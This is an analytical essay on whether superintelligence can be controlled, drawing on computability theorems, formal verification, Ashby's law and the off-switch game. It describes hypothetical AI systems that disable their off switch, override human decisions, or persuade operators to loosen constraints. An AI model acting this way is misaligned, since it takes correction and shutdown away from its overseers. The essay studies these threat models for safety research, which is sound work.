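The last two blanks work together. In a podcast interview, Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2026), Yampolskiy imagines a system that makes billions of decisions a minute, where one decision in a billion is fatal. If each decision has a chance p of going fatally wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in n decisions is

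1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a billion and the system makes a billion decisions a minute, the chance of disaster is 63 per cent after one minute and more than 99 per cent after five. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent for a year would require p to be about one in 50 million billion.

That result depends on the assumption that every decision carries a fresh risk. If instead there is a 1 per cent chance that the design contains a fatal flaw, and a design without the flaw never fails, the chance of disaster stays at or below 1 per cent whether T is a year or a thousand years. Someone who argues that control must fail eventually is therefore also making a claim about what causes failures.

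### What "cannot" means

The word "cannot" in the sentence also has at least three meanings. Something is logically impossible if it contradicts itself, and physically impossible if it conflicts with the laws of nature. It is practically impossible if people lack the knowledge, time or resources to do it. Flying to the Moon was practically impossible in 1900 but possible by 1969.

In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes between proving from stated axioms that something is impossible and saying "I can't see any way to do that". Perpetual motion is his example of the first. We understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them that obeys known physics could run forever. The second describes the speaker's knowledge, so it can change as the speaker learns more. Yudkowsky reports that all his own uses of "impossible" had been of this second kind. He at first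 ignored the problem of giving a superintelligence good aims because it was "obviously impossible", and later worked on it as a merely extremely difficult problem.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky warns that anyone who calls friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute. He adds that humans are minds too, and that some of them are nice. Humans are a counterexample to the claim that no mind could be friendly, but not to a claim about superintelligences, because no human is one. In the same passage, Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that the problem can be solved but that nobody will solve it in time.

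Yampolskiy set out to prove impossibility in the mathematical sense, but in the 2026 interview he also defends a practical impossibility. The interviewer, Brian Keating, raised the physicist David Deutsch's view that there is no limit to what humans can explain. Yampolskiy answered that a person with pencil, paper and infinite time could probably work out everything, but that no human can check a proof a billion pages long. This limit comes from the length of a human life and the size of a human memory, so the next discovery would not remove it. Better tools could still overcome it, if people had good reason to trust them. Yampolskiy also says in the interview that the halting problem, on which the best-known undecidability proofs rest, is not his main concern.

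### Who holds each version, and what would count against it

The no-design version sets S to every possible superintelligence. Rudnick holds it in its logical form, and Yampolskiy's boldest statements come close. The notes to another interview with him, The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods* (2026), present safe general superintelligence as "a mathematical impossibility". They also describe his 99 per cent figure for human extinction as an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast, so it should not be averaged with other people's estimates.

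One controllable design would refute this version. If the claim is that control is logically impossible, the design only has to be free of contradiction, as the computer with the one-hour battery is. If the claim is that control is physically impossible, the design must also obey the laws of nature. In either case, it must provide the kind of control in dispute for the whole period in dispute. A superintelligence that answers one question and then stops might refute the claim that an off switch can't control any superintelligence for an hour, but not the claim that no superintelligence can be controlled while it runs an economy for a decade.

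The no-guarantee version sets e to zero. Haider calls the containment problem "fundamentally unsolvable", but the paper goes on to recommend safeguards with a small but non-zero error rate, so Haider holds the no-guarantee version. Yampolskiy gives an argument for this version in his interview. Every proof that software is safe relies on a checker, which would itself have to be checked, so people can become more and more confident but "you never get 100%". He points out that mathematicians have found errors in proofs that others had cited for years.

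If e is zero, hardly any evidence could count against the claim, so it is uninformative. If e is set above zero, say at one in a million over a century, the claim becomes more informative because a good enough safety case could refute it. The regress of checkers does not show that every such figure is impossible to achieve.

The present-methods version narrows S to systems that people build much as they build AI today. Its best-known statement is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Yudkowsky says there that nothing in his argument is "impossible in principle". He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of a simple solution that went unused for decades is the function that each unit in a neural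 network applies to its input. Researchers mostly used a complicated function that worked badly in large networks, until they adopted one that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful system that carried out one decisive task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not care whether people achieve this through control or alignment. He claims that, with current techniques, we are not on course to meet even this standard on the first attempt that matters.

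MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky helped start, takes the same side. *The Problem* (2025) says MIRI's staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The date matters to this version of the claim because the sooner superintelligence arrives, the more its makers will have to rely on methods like today's.

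In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* (The House, 2026), Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative UK MP, writes that if developers build a superintelligence with "anything resembling today's technical methods", "nobody will control it once it exists". The word "resembling" is vague. AI systems may soon devise training methods that no human has thought of, and it is unclear whether those would resemble today's. A supporter could answer that using systems trained by today's methods to do the research is a continuation of those methods.

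This version is the most open to evidence. A reliable way to read a system's aims from its weights would count against it, as would a long record of keeping control as systems became more capable. But that record would come from systems weaker than a superintelligence, and *AGI Ruin* predicts that many of the worst problems will appear only once systems are dangerous. Someone who accepts that prediction will learn little from good behaviour before then. The claim can also be too strong even if the worry is right. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and MIRI, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the view that it is more than 98 per cent likely.

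The speakers fill in the blanks very differently:

| | Systems (S) | Control (C) | Controllers (P) | Time (T) | Chance of failure (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudnick | Every superintelligence | Any significant limit | Humans | As long as the system exists | Zero |
| Haider | AGI and superintelligence, mainly self-improving | Full prediction and safe behaviour in every situation | Not specified | Not specified | Zero |
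| *AGI Ruin* | Powerful AGI built by methods now within reach | Not killing everyone, by any means | People today, on the first critical try | Long enough for one decisive task | Close to one |
| Sobel | Superintelligence built by methods like today's | Not defined | Anyone | From the moment it exists | Not stated |

*AGI Ruin* covers far fewer systems than Haider does, but its claim about them is more alarming. Haider's no-guarantee version, with e at zero, means only that some risk remains, while the present-methods version in *AGI Ruin*, with e close to one, means that people would almost certainly fail.

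### Defending one version and concluding from another

"Superintelligence is uncontrollable" can mean any of the three versions, so a speaker can defend a weak one and then draw a conclusion that requires a strong one, perhaps without noticing. Yampolskiy does this in one sentence of the introduction to his 2022 paper, where he pairs the point that AI can never be 100 per cent safe with the claim that the control problem "is not solvable". The lack of complete safety does not imply that control would fail.

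Yampolskiy connects the two by arguing that a single failure could kill everyone. In the interview he agrees that people can make software good enough for ordinary use, but asks whether anyone would trust a large software package if its first mistake would be fatal. This is a serious argument for setting e very low, but it needs evidence about how likely a failure is and whether people could recover from it. The impossibility of a guarantee doesn't provide that evidence.

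Sobel's premise concerns methods like today's, but the bill Sobel proposes would prohibit developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom by any method. A further premise could support the broader ban, for instance that nobody could yet tell a safe new method from an unsafe one. Sobel also quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. That advice to wait fits the premise better than an unlimited ban does.

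In a summary, Aguirre's *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* combines two versions of the claim. It begins with the systems that humanity is "on track" to develop, which suggests the present-methods version. It then calls a contest with a superintelligence a losing one "regardless of initial constraints", which doesn't depend on the method. Evidence about today's training methods could support the first claim without affecting the second.

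Critics can make the same mistake in the other direction. The computer with the one-hour battery refutes Rudnick, and Yudkowsky's imaginary textbook describes a world in which people solve the problem. Neither is a reason to expect that the next company to try will succeed.

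## Do mathematical results prove that control is impossible?

An argument that no design for a superintelligence can be controlled must cover systems nobody has built or imagined. Some theorems are that general, and several researchers have applied a group of them from computability theory to superintelligence. Computability theory studies which questions a computer can answer, with no limit on its speed or running time. The best known of these theorems is about whether a program will ever finish.

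### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will finish, while one that starts at one and keeps adding one never will. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it found an exception. It finishes only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could tell whether it finishes would have settled the conjecture.

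The halting problem is to find a single program that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the given program would halt on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

Suppose that someone has written one and called it Halts. Anyone could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and does the following:

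1. It uses Halts to find out whether P would finish if P received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

Suppose Contrary is given its own text as input. It runs forever if Halts reports that it will finish, and stops if Halts reports that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so no version of Halts can always be right. The proof doesn't depend on the computer's speed or the programmer's skill, so a superintelligence could not write such a version either.

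### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used Turing's theorem to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. They call a system containable if some strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. In their strategy, a function Harm(R, D) decides whether a program R would harm people when it runs on D, a description of the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run otherwise, so Control can be perfect only if Harm always answers correctly.

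They then prove that a perfect Harm cannot exist:

1. Suppose that Harm always finishes and gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I inside an isolated computer hurts nobody.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm. It runs T on I and, if that run ends, carries out HarmHumans, an explicit procedure that harms people.
4. If T halts on I, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and harms nobody.
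5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I.
6. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

The same argument works for actions other than harm. If HarmHumans is replaced with "print a password", it shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints a password. Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice proved in 1953, extends this result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

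To connect their proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program and that at least one operation available to it harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version says this only of "total containment" and adds that the best people can hope for is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

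The proof is sound, but it does not depend on intelligence. HaltHarm is two instructions long, and the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of absolute safety and trust them for practical purposes. They doubt that such trust would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle whether it would be.

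The assumption about simulation adds less than it seems to. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, yet people can prove a great deal about the particular program it is running. A superintelligence could run HaltHarm, but the theorem doesn't show whether it would.

### Undecidable in general, settled in particular

A question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. For a single program and a single input, either an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. Finding out which one does can be easy, hard or beyond anyone's ability.

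Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a game called Busy Beaver. Players look for the Turing machine of a given size that takes the most steps, or writes the most symbols, before it halts. A Turing machine is a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules, and its size is the number of "states" in the table. No algorithm can find the winner for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that no one yet knew whether about 40 machines with only five states would halt, and argued that inspecting a superintelligence would surely be harder.

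Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since settled all of them, proving for each of 181,385,789 five-state machines whether it halts. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Because no universal method exists, they wrote many "deciders", programs that each recognise one family of behaviour. These settled all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the whole argument. In 1990 the researcher Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this value.

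For some programs, it is hard or impossible to prove what they will do. Blanchard and colleagues describe six-state machines whose behaviour they believe poses hard mathematical problems. Researchers have built a machine with 748 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict themselves. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such axioms, if they are consistent, cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that this machine runs forever. An engineer who wants a provably safe system has to avoid programs like these, but nobody has to build a system whose safety depends on an unsolved problem such as Goldbach's conjecture.

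### A checker that may answer "not proven"

Imagine a hospital that accepts software for a drug pump only if the software can never order a dose above 10 units. Each supplier must send a proof along with the program. The hospital's checker goes through the proof line by line and confirms that every step follows from the program's text and the rules of logic. A proof has a finite length, so the checker always finishes, and it answers either "proven" or "not proven". Three suppliers send programs:

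- **Program A** estimates the dose by a method too complicated for anyone at the hospital to follow. Its last step orders either the estimate or 10 units, whichever is smaller. The proof needs only that last step, and the checker admits the program.
- **Program B** orders 50 units. It has no valid proof, and the checker rejects it.
- **Program C** searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and orders 50 units if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, C never orders anything and is safe. But a proof that C is safe would also be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, and until somebody supplies one the checker rejects C.

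A checker that works correctly is never wrong about the programs it admits, but it does reject some safe ones. No cleverer version could avoid this entirely, because some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, a computer could run any program on one input after another while also searching through all possible proofs, shortest first. It would eventually find either an excessive dose or a proof that the program is safe. The computer could then settle every case, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

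| Type of checker | Admits unsafe programs? | Rejects safe programs? | Can it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Never | Never | No |
| Demands a proof | Never | Sometimes | Yes |
| Runs a limited number of tests and rejects any program that fails one | Sometimes | Never | Yes |
| Rejects everything | Never | Always | Yes |

Alfonseca and colleagues are right that errors are unavoidable, but a checker can err only by blocking harmless programs. Their definition of containment excludes such a checker because it requires the strategy to let every harmless program run. The supplier of Program C can also solve the problem by adding the same last step as Program A. Researchers already use programs that can decline to give a verdict. For example, the deciders in *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN.

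### What formal verification can and cannot promise

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification. An easy case is a noughts-and-crosses program whose specification is that it never loses. If the program moves first and always makes the same move in the same position, its opponent can reply in at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 ways over a whole game. Playing through all 384 and finding no loss proves that the program never loses when it moves first, as long as the computer runs it correctly.

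Operators can also ensure that a large learned model halts, because its network does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of output and they can limit the number of pieces. One obstacle to a proof is the number of possible inputs. A prompt of 1,000 characters, stored as 8,000 bits, could take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ forms, too many for any computer to try. The proof for Program A covers every case without trying each one, but it relies on a last step that limits the dose. A learned model's weights contain no such step, so someone would have to find a proof in billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

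Writing the specification is a separate problem. "Never harm anyone" has no exact meaning, unlike "never lose" in noughts and crosses. The philosopher Derek Leben asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property is harmful, and how likely a harm has to be before it counts.

A proof also guarantees only what the specification covers. The hospital's proof shows that no order exceeds 10 units, but not that 10 units is safe for a child or that someone has loaded the right drug. A specification for a superintelligence that ran an economy would need a model of how people and institutions respond to the system, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

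Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification for superintelligence partly because, they say, it works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the world. This is a serious objection. They also object that people would write a superintelligence in a general-purpose programming language, but this objection is weaker. Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for every program in such a language, but people regularly prove things about particular programs.

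A very capable AI system might be good at finding proofs, and people would not have to trust it, because a simple checker can verify a proof that was very hard to find. Some researchers propose building such checks into the chips that AI systems run on. But proving that a system meets its specification doesn't show that the specification expresses what people want.

### Does Rice's theorem apply to containment?

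Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem may not apply to containment. The theorem covers a property only if any two programs with the same outputs either both have it or both lack it. Suppose two programs always give the same harmless output, but one briefly writes a secret into its memory and then erases it. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so that program is not contained, even though the other one is.

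Fox makes a similar argument about speed. If a chatbot took a year to answer each question, people would hesitate to call it intelligent, however good its answers were. If an autonomous bus takes too long to choose an action before a crash, the worst outcome may happen. A programmer can always slow a program down without changing its outputs, so Rice's theorem does not cover a property that includes a time limit. Fox proves that the theorem does not cover such properties, but only conjectures that intelligence and morality include time limits.

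A property that falls outside Rice's theorem can still be undecidable, as Fox acknowledges. Fox also accepts that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs. The example of the secret in memory doesn't help much, because Alfonseca and colleagues derived their main theorem directly from the halting problem. HaltHarm still defeats the checker if T does only arithmetic and never handles a secret, since the halting problem is undecidable even for such programs.

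Time limits make more of a difference. Suppose a program must finish within a million steps and has finitely many possible inputs. A checker can then run it on every input for up to a million steps and examine each output. This works even for HaltHarm, because the checker can reject any program that exceeds the limit. The question is now decidable, although there may be far too many inputs to try.

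Fox also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that people can choose what to build, so they do not have to work out how to control an arbitrary intelligent machine. If they had to, Russell writes, "we would be toast." Fox worries, however, that powerful models are becoming so opaque that they might as well have come from outer space.

### Building from parts that halt

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes using that choice. The paper accepts that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It suggests building models from a small set of parts proven to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of a simple neural network does a fixed amount of calculation, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes.

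They then add a filter. A "judge" function checks each input and output, and if it rejects the pair, the system returns a standard output that the judge accepts. The whole system therefore satisfies the judge whatever the network calculates. Program A ends with a filter of this kind.

Agents break the guarantee, as Melo and colleagues point out. An agent's loop may never end, and the judge examines only one output at a time. An agent that ordered the ingredients of a poison separately might pass every check. In the journal version, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, they would force every system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps, for instance with a counter. They also suggest giving the system a goal of the form

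U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. If the largest reward is 100 and the cost at step t is 2ᵗ, carrying on is a net loss from step 7, when the cost reaches 128. The counter is the safer choice. It stops any system that cannot tamper with it, whereas the formula works only if the system really does pursue that goal.

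Melo and colleagues claim that if a system always halts, a computer could in principle check whether it is aligned. They do not claim that halting makes a system aligned. A program can do terrible harm in one second and then stop. To keep the alignment check manageable, they suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of a single megabit of memory. A billion computers, each making a billion checks a second, would still need about two weeks to make 2⁸⁰ checks.

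They say the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. The drug pump's judge is one line, but a superintelligence's would have to express what people want in every situation the system might meet, which is a large part of the alignment problem. Their argument shows that people can build systems with guarantees, but not that any of those systems could be a superintelligence.

### Self-modification and finite hardware

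Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that an obstacle remains even if systems are limited to finite, halting machines. The paper accepts that a computer can in principle check any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can tell, for every safety rule, whether the rule holds on all possible finite systems. Each system is finite, but there is no largest one, so a search through all of them would never end. Even a single system can be too big to search, and the paper gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

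However, operators normally need a certificate only for the computer they have, or for all computers up to some maximum size. Proving that a chess program never makes an illegal move also doesn't require searching 10⁴⁴ positions. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system able to modify itself will change after people check it, so the certificate must cover whatever it becomes. The argument about hardware therefore depends on the argument about self-modification.

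Gumbau Mezquita imagines a rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same status through the change is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify that a system will stay safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing.

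Two of the conditions are restrictive. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and the successor's behaviour must depend only on how the current program behaves, not on how it is written. But self-modifying systems normally work by editing their own code or weights.

Suppose instead that a system installs a new version of itself only if that version comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. If the first version is safe, every later version is safe too. The drug pump could rewrite its method of estimating doses every night forever, and people could still certify from the start that no order would exceed 10 units. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not apply to this system, because the rule never makes a safe program unsafe.

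Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting self-modification in this way avoids the theorem but rules out some self-improvement. The system has to pass up every improvement that it cannot prove safe, and it must never alter the check itself.

Whether a system with these restrictions could still be a superintelligence depends on the definition. Gumbau Mezquita defines general intelligence to include open-ended self-modification, which excludes restricted systems. But people are generally intelligent even though they cannot redesign their own brains at will, and Bostrom and most later writers use "superintelligence" to mean a level of performance. A restricted system might be weaker than its unrestricted rivals, as Vinge predicted for machines with strict built-in rules, but that is a claim about engineering and competition that none of these theorems proves.

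Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for any checker that uses only a program's behavior on a limited set of inputs, some program behaves well on all of those inputs and badly on others. For example, a program tested on the numbers from 0 to 1,000 can give the right answer for all of them and the wrong one from 1,001 onwards. This matters in practice because developers of large models rely heavily on tests.

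But Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in extending the result to every checker that finishes in a finite time. A checker that reads the last step of Program A can confirm a limit on every possible dose without running the program. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only an equally general AI system could supervise a general AI system, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. The same mistake weakens this argument, because a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than the system that found them.

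### Which version do the theorems support?

The mathematical results do not support the claim that no superintelligence design could be controlled. They show that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but people might still be able to control a particular design. Ruling that out would require showing that every possible superintelligence is among the programs that people cannot prove safe, and none of these papers does so.

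The theorems support a narrow form of the no-guarantee version. No method that works on every possible system can approve all the safe ones without also approving some unsafe ones. But the theorems allow a guarantee that a system meets its specification, if people design the system so that they can prove things about it. Whether that guarantee amounts to control depends on what the specification covers and how well it matches the world.

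Some recent work still states the conclusion more strongly. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) write that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable" for sufficiently general systems, citing Gödel's and Turing's theorems. This claim is only about perfect alignment, and they go on to propose a partial form of control in which AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. Their experiment had language models debate ten ethical topics and measured how easily other participants could change the models' opinions, so it doesn't test the impossibility claim.

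The theorems have little bearing on the present-methods version of the claim. They help explain why no amount of testing can guarantee that a learned model is safe, but the present-methods version predicts that people would actually lose control. Support for that prediction has to come from how trained systems behave when people try to correct or stop them, or from arguments about what more capable systems would do, including proofs about when an agent gains by avoiding shutdown.

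## Must a more capable system escape a less capable controller?

People often control others who are cleverer than they are. A guard can hold a brilliant prisoner, and a board can dismiss a chief executive who understands the business better than any director. Aguirre thinks such control would fail with a superintelligence. Some arguments for this rest only on the system's ability, so they would apply whatever its goals were. Others depend on what the system would gain by escaping.

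### Aguirre's three arguments

Aguirre's 2025 paper gives three reasons why people could not keep a superintelligence under meaningful control, as the five requirements define it. First, control is a contest that people would lose to a faster, more strategic and more capable system. Second, even if the system were perfectly aligned, the gap in speed and complexity would leave people in control in name only. Third, companies and governments racing one another would weaken their own safeguards.

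The contest argument assumes that the system is trying to get free. Aguirre's claim that people would lose whatever constraints they started with also assumes that ability outweighs every other advantage, which is too strong. A chess grandmaster left with only a king cannot beat a beginner, because a lone king can't give checkmate. But while the grandmaster can't talk the beginner into handing back the queen, a superintelligence might persuade its operators to loosen a constraint, so a constraint is only as strong as the people and machines that maintain it.

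Aguirre illustrates the speed argument with a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, describes how well-meaning staff find ways to work around a boss who is hardly ever available. If the staff have ten decisions a day that need approval, 500 pile up in each of the executive's own days. An executive who can consider only ten of them has to let the staff settle the other 98 per cent.

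The executive has lost control of the details even though nobody in this company is disloyal. But the executive might still have the power to set the company's aims or to close it, much as the owners of ordinary companies keep some control while leaving nearly all decisions to other people. That power is less useful the faster things can go wrong. The executive has about a week to notice a mistake that takes a year to ruin the company, but less than half an hour to notice one that takes a day.

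The executive could order the company to slow down, as a computer's operators can slow the computer, but they might not, because of the competition Aguirre describes. His examples in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the earlier essay Keep the Future Human, are a chief executive whose competitors use AI aides to make faster and better decisions, and a military commander whose enemy does the same. Either would fall behind by working without such a system or by checking everything it recommends. Its advice is good "over and over again", until the human's job is to click "yes, go ahead". The human can refuse at any time, but each refusal puts them at a disadvantage to their rivals.

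This is a prediction about how people will act under pressure, and it would fail if they agreed to remove that pressure. Aguirre accepts that a path to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, through formally verified systems built with extreme care and made more capable gradually. He thinks following it would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His arguments therefore support the claim that present methods can't control superintelligence, but not the claim that no design could, though some of his wording suggests the stronger claim.

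### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Keep the Future Human also gives the gap in ability a formal basis, Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety. "Variety" here means the number of different things that can happen, or that a controller can do.

Suppose a storm can raise a reservoir by any whole number of metres from 0 to 7, and the operator has one gate. Opening it lowers the water by 4 metres, and leaving it shut does nothing. So there are eight possible disturbances and two possible responses. The operator's best rule is to leave the gate shut for rises of 0 to 3 metres and open it for rises of 4 to 7 metres. The water then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres above normal.

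No rule can do better. With eight storms and two responses, the operator must give the same response to at least four of the storms. Different storms leave different water levels if the response is the same, so at least four levels remain possible. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the division into subtraction:

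V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

which here is 3 − 1 = 2, and 2² = 4. No experiment could overthrow this, as *Ashby Ch 11*, an explanation of Ashby's original chapter, points out, because the law only describes which tables of disturbances, responses and outcomes are possible.

Aguirre takes the law to mean, roughly, that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom. A superintelligence would have far more degrees of freedom than people have knobs and dials, so he compares people to a fern trying to control General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws read "do what the fern wants", the fern could not use them.

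The law does not go that far. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that the popular version, which requires the controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". It leaves out buffering, which reduces the disturbances before the controller has to respond. The fuller formula subtracts a further term, K, for buffering:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K.

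If upstream basins hold back enough water that only rises of 0 or 4 metres reach the reservoir, K is 2 and the operator can keep the level constant with the same single gate. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

The controllers of a superintelligence could likewise reduce the variety of outcomes by limiting the system's choices. If it can choose only from eight drug candidates that chemists have already approved, it can produce only eight outcomes, however complicated its reasoning.

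Controllers may not need to hold everything constant either. If the reservoir's wall is 5 metres high, all four remaining water levels are safe. *Requisite variety*, an online discussion of how the law applies to AGI, makes a similar point and describes three possible futures. The disturbances might outgrow people's ability to respond, even though the AI system's goal is for people to be in control. People might enhance their own minds and keep up. Or the disturbances people face might stay constant while the system behind them becomes more complex.

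The law does not apply to an off switch. It assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. Cutting a computer's power, however, stops it whatever its internal state, although people still have to know when to do so.

These replies have drawbacks. A system that can only pick from eight drugs is much less useful than one that can design its own, and a system trying to gain more freedom could look for outcomes its controllers had not thought to block. People could increase their own variety by using other AI systems as assistants, but then they would have to control the assistants. Aguirre imagines the fern persuading a six-year-old to look after it, the six-year-old writing instructions for a seven-year-old, and so on up to the head of General Motors. If there are twelve steps and each passes on the fern's wishes correctly 95 per cent of the time, they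 arrive intact 54 per cent of the time. If each step is 99.9 per cent reliable, that rises to 99 per cent. We can't use Ashby's law to work out which reliability is closer to the truth for AI systems.

### The off-switch game

Unlike a storm, a machine with a goal might have a reason to stop its controls from working. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot built to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off once it worked out that it would then fail to bring the coffee, even if it had no fear of death.

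In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a kind of machine that would leave its off switch alone. Their robot is designed to do whatever is best for a particular human but is uncertain what that is. It has a plan and three options: carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or defer, by telling the human about the plan and letting them either allow it or press the switch.

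Suppose the robot thinks that its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

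If the human never makes mistakes, the robot does best by deferring and has no reason to disable the switch, because the human will press it exactly when the plan is bad. If the human makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. Acting at once is worth 2, so the robot stops deferring to a human who is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

The figure of 40 per cent follows from a general rule. If the robot assigns probability *p* to its plan being good, and the human's error rate is *e*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. For any *p* above one half, deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the robot defers only to a human who is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. At *p* = 0.99, it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions, and at *p* = 1, it defers only to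 someone who never errs.

This is why the result weakens as a system becomes more certain about what people want, as a superintelligence probably would. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes, for several models of a fallible human, that the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer errors when more is at stake, which makes deferring to them more attractive for important decisions.

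A machine can be right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Overriding is dangerous when the machine is overconfident. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 to the human, a bad plan is worth −10, and switching the robot off is worth 0. A robot that believes 99.9 per cent of its plans are good will override a human who misjudges one plan in a hundred. If only 60 per cent of its plans are in fact good, overriding is worth 2 on average to the human, while deferring would be worth 5.9.

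Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. The robot would then defer more but be less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, use that source and then decide for itself.

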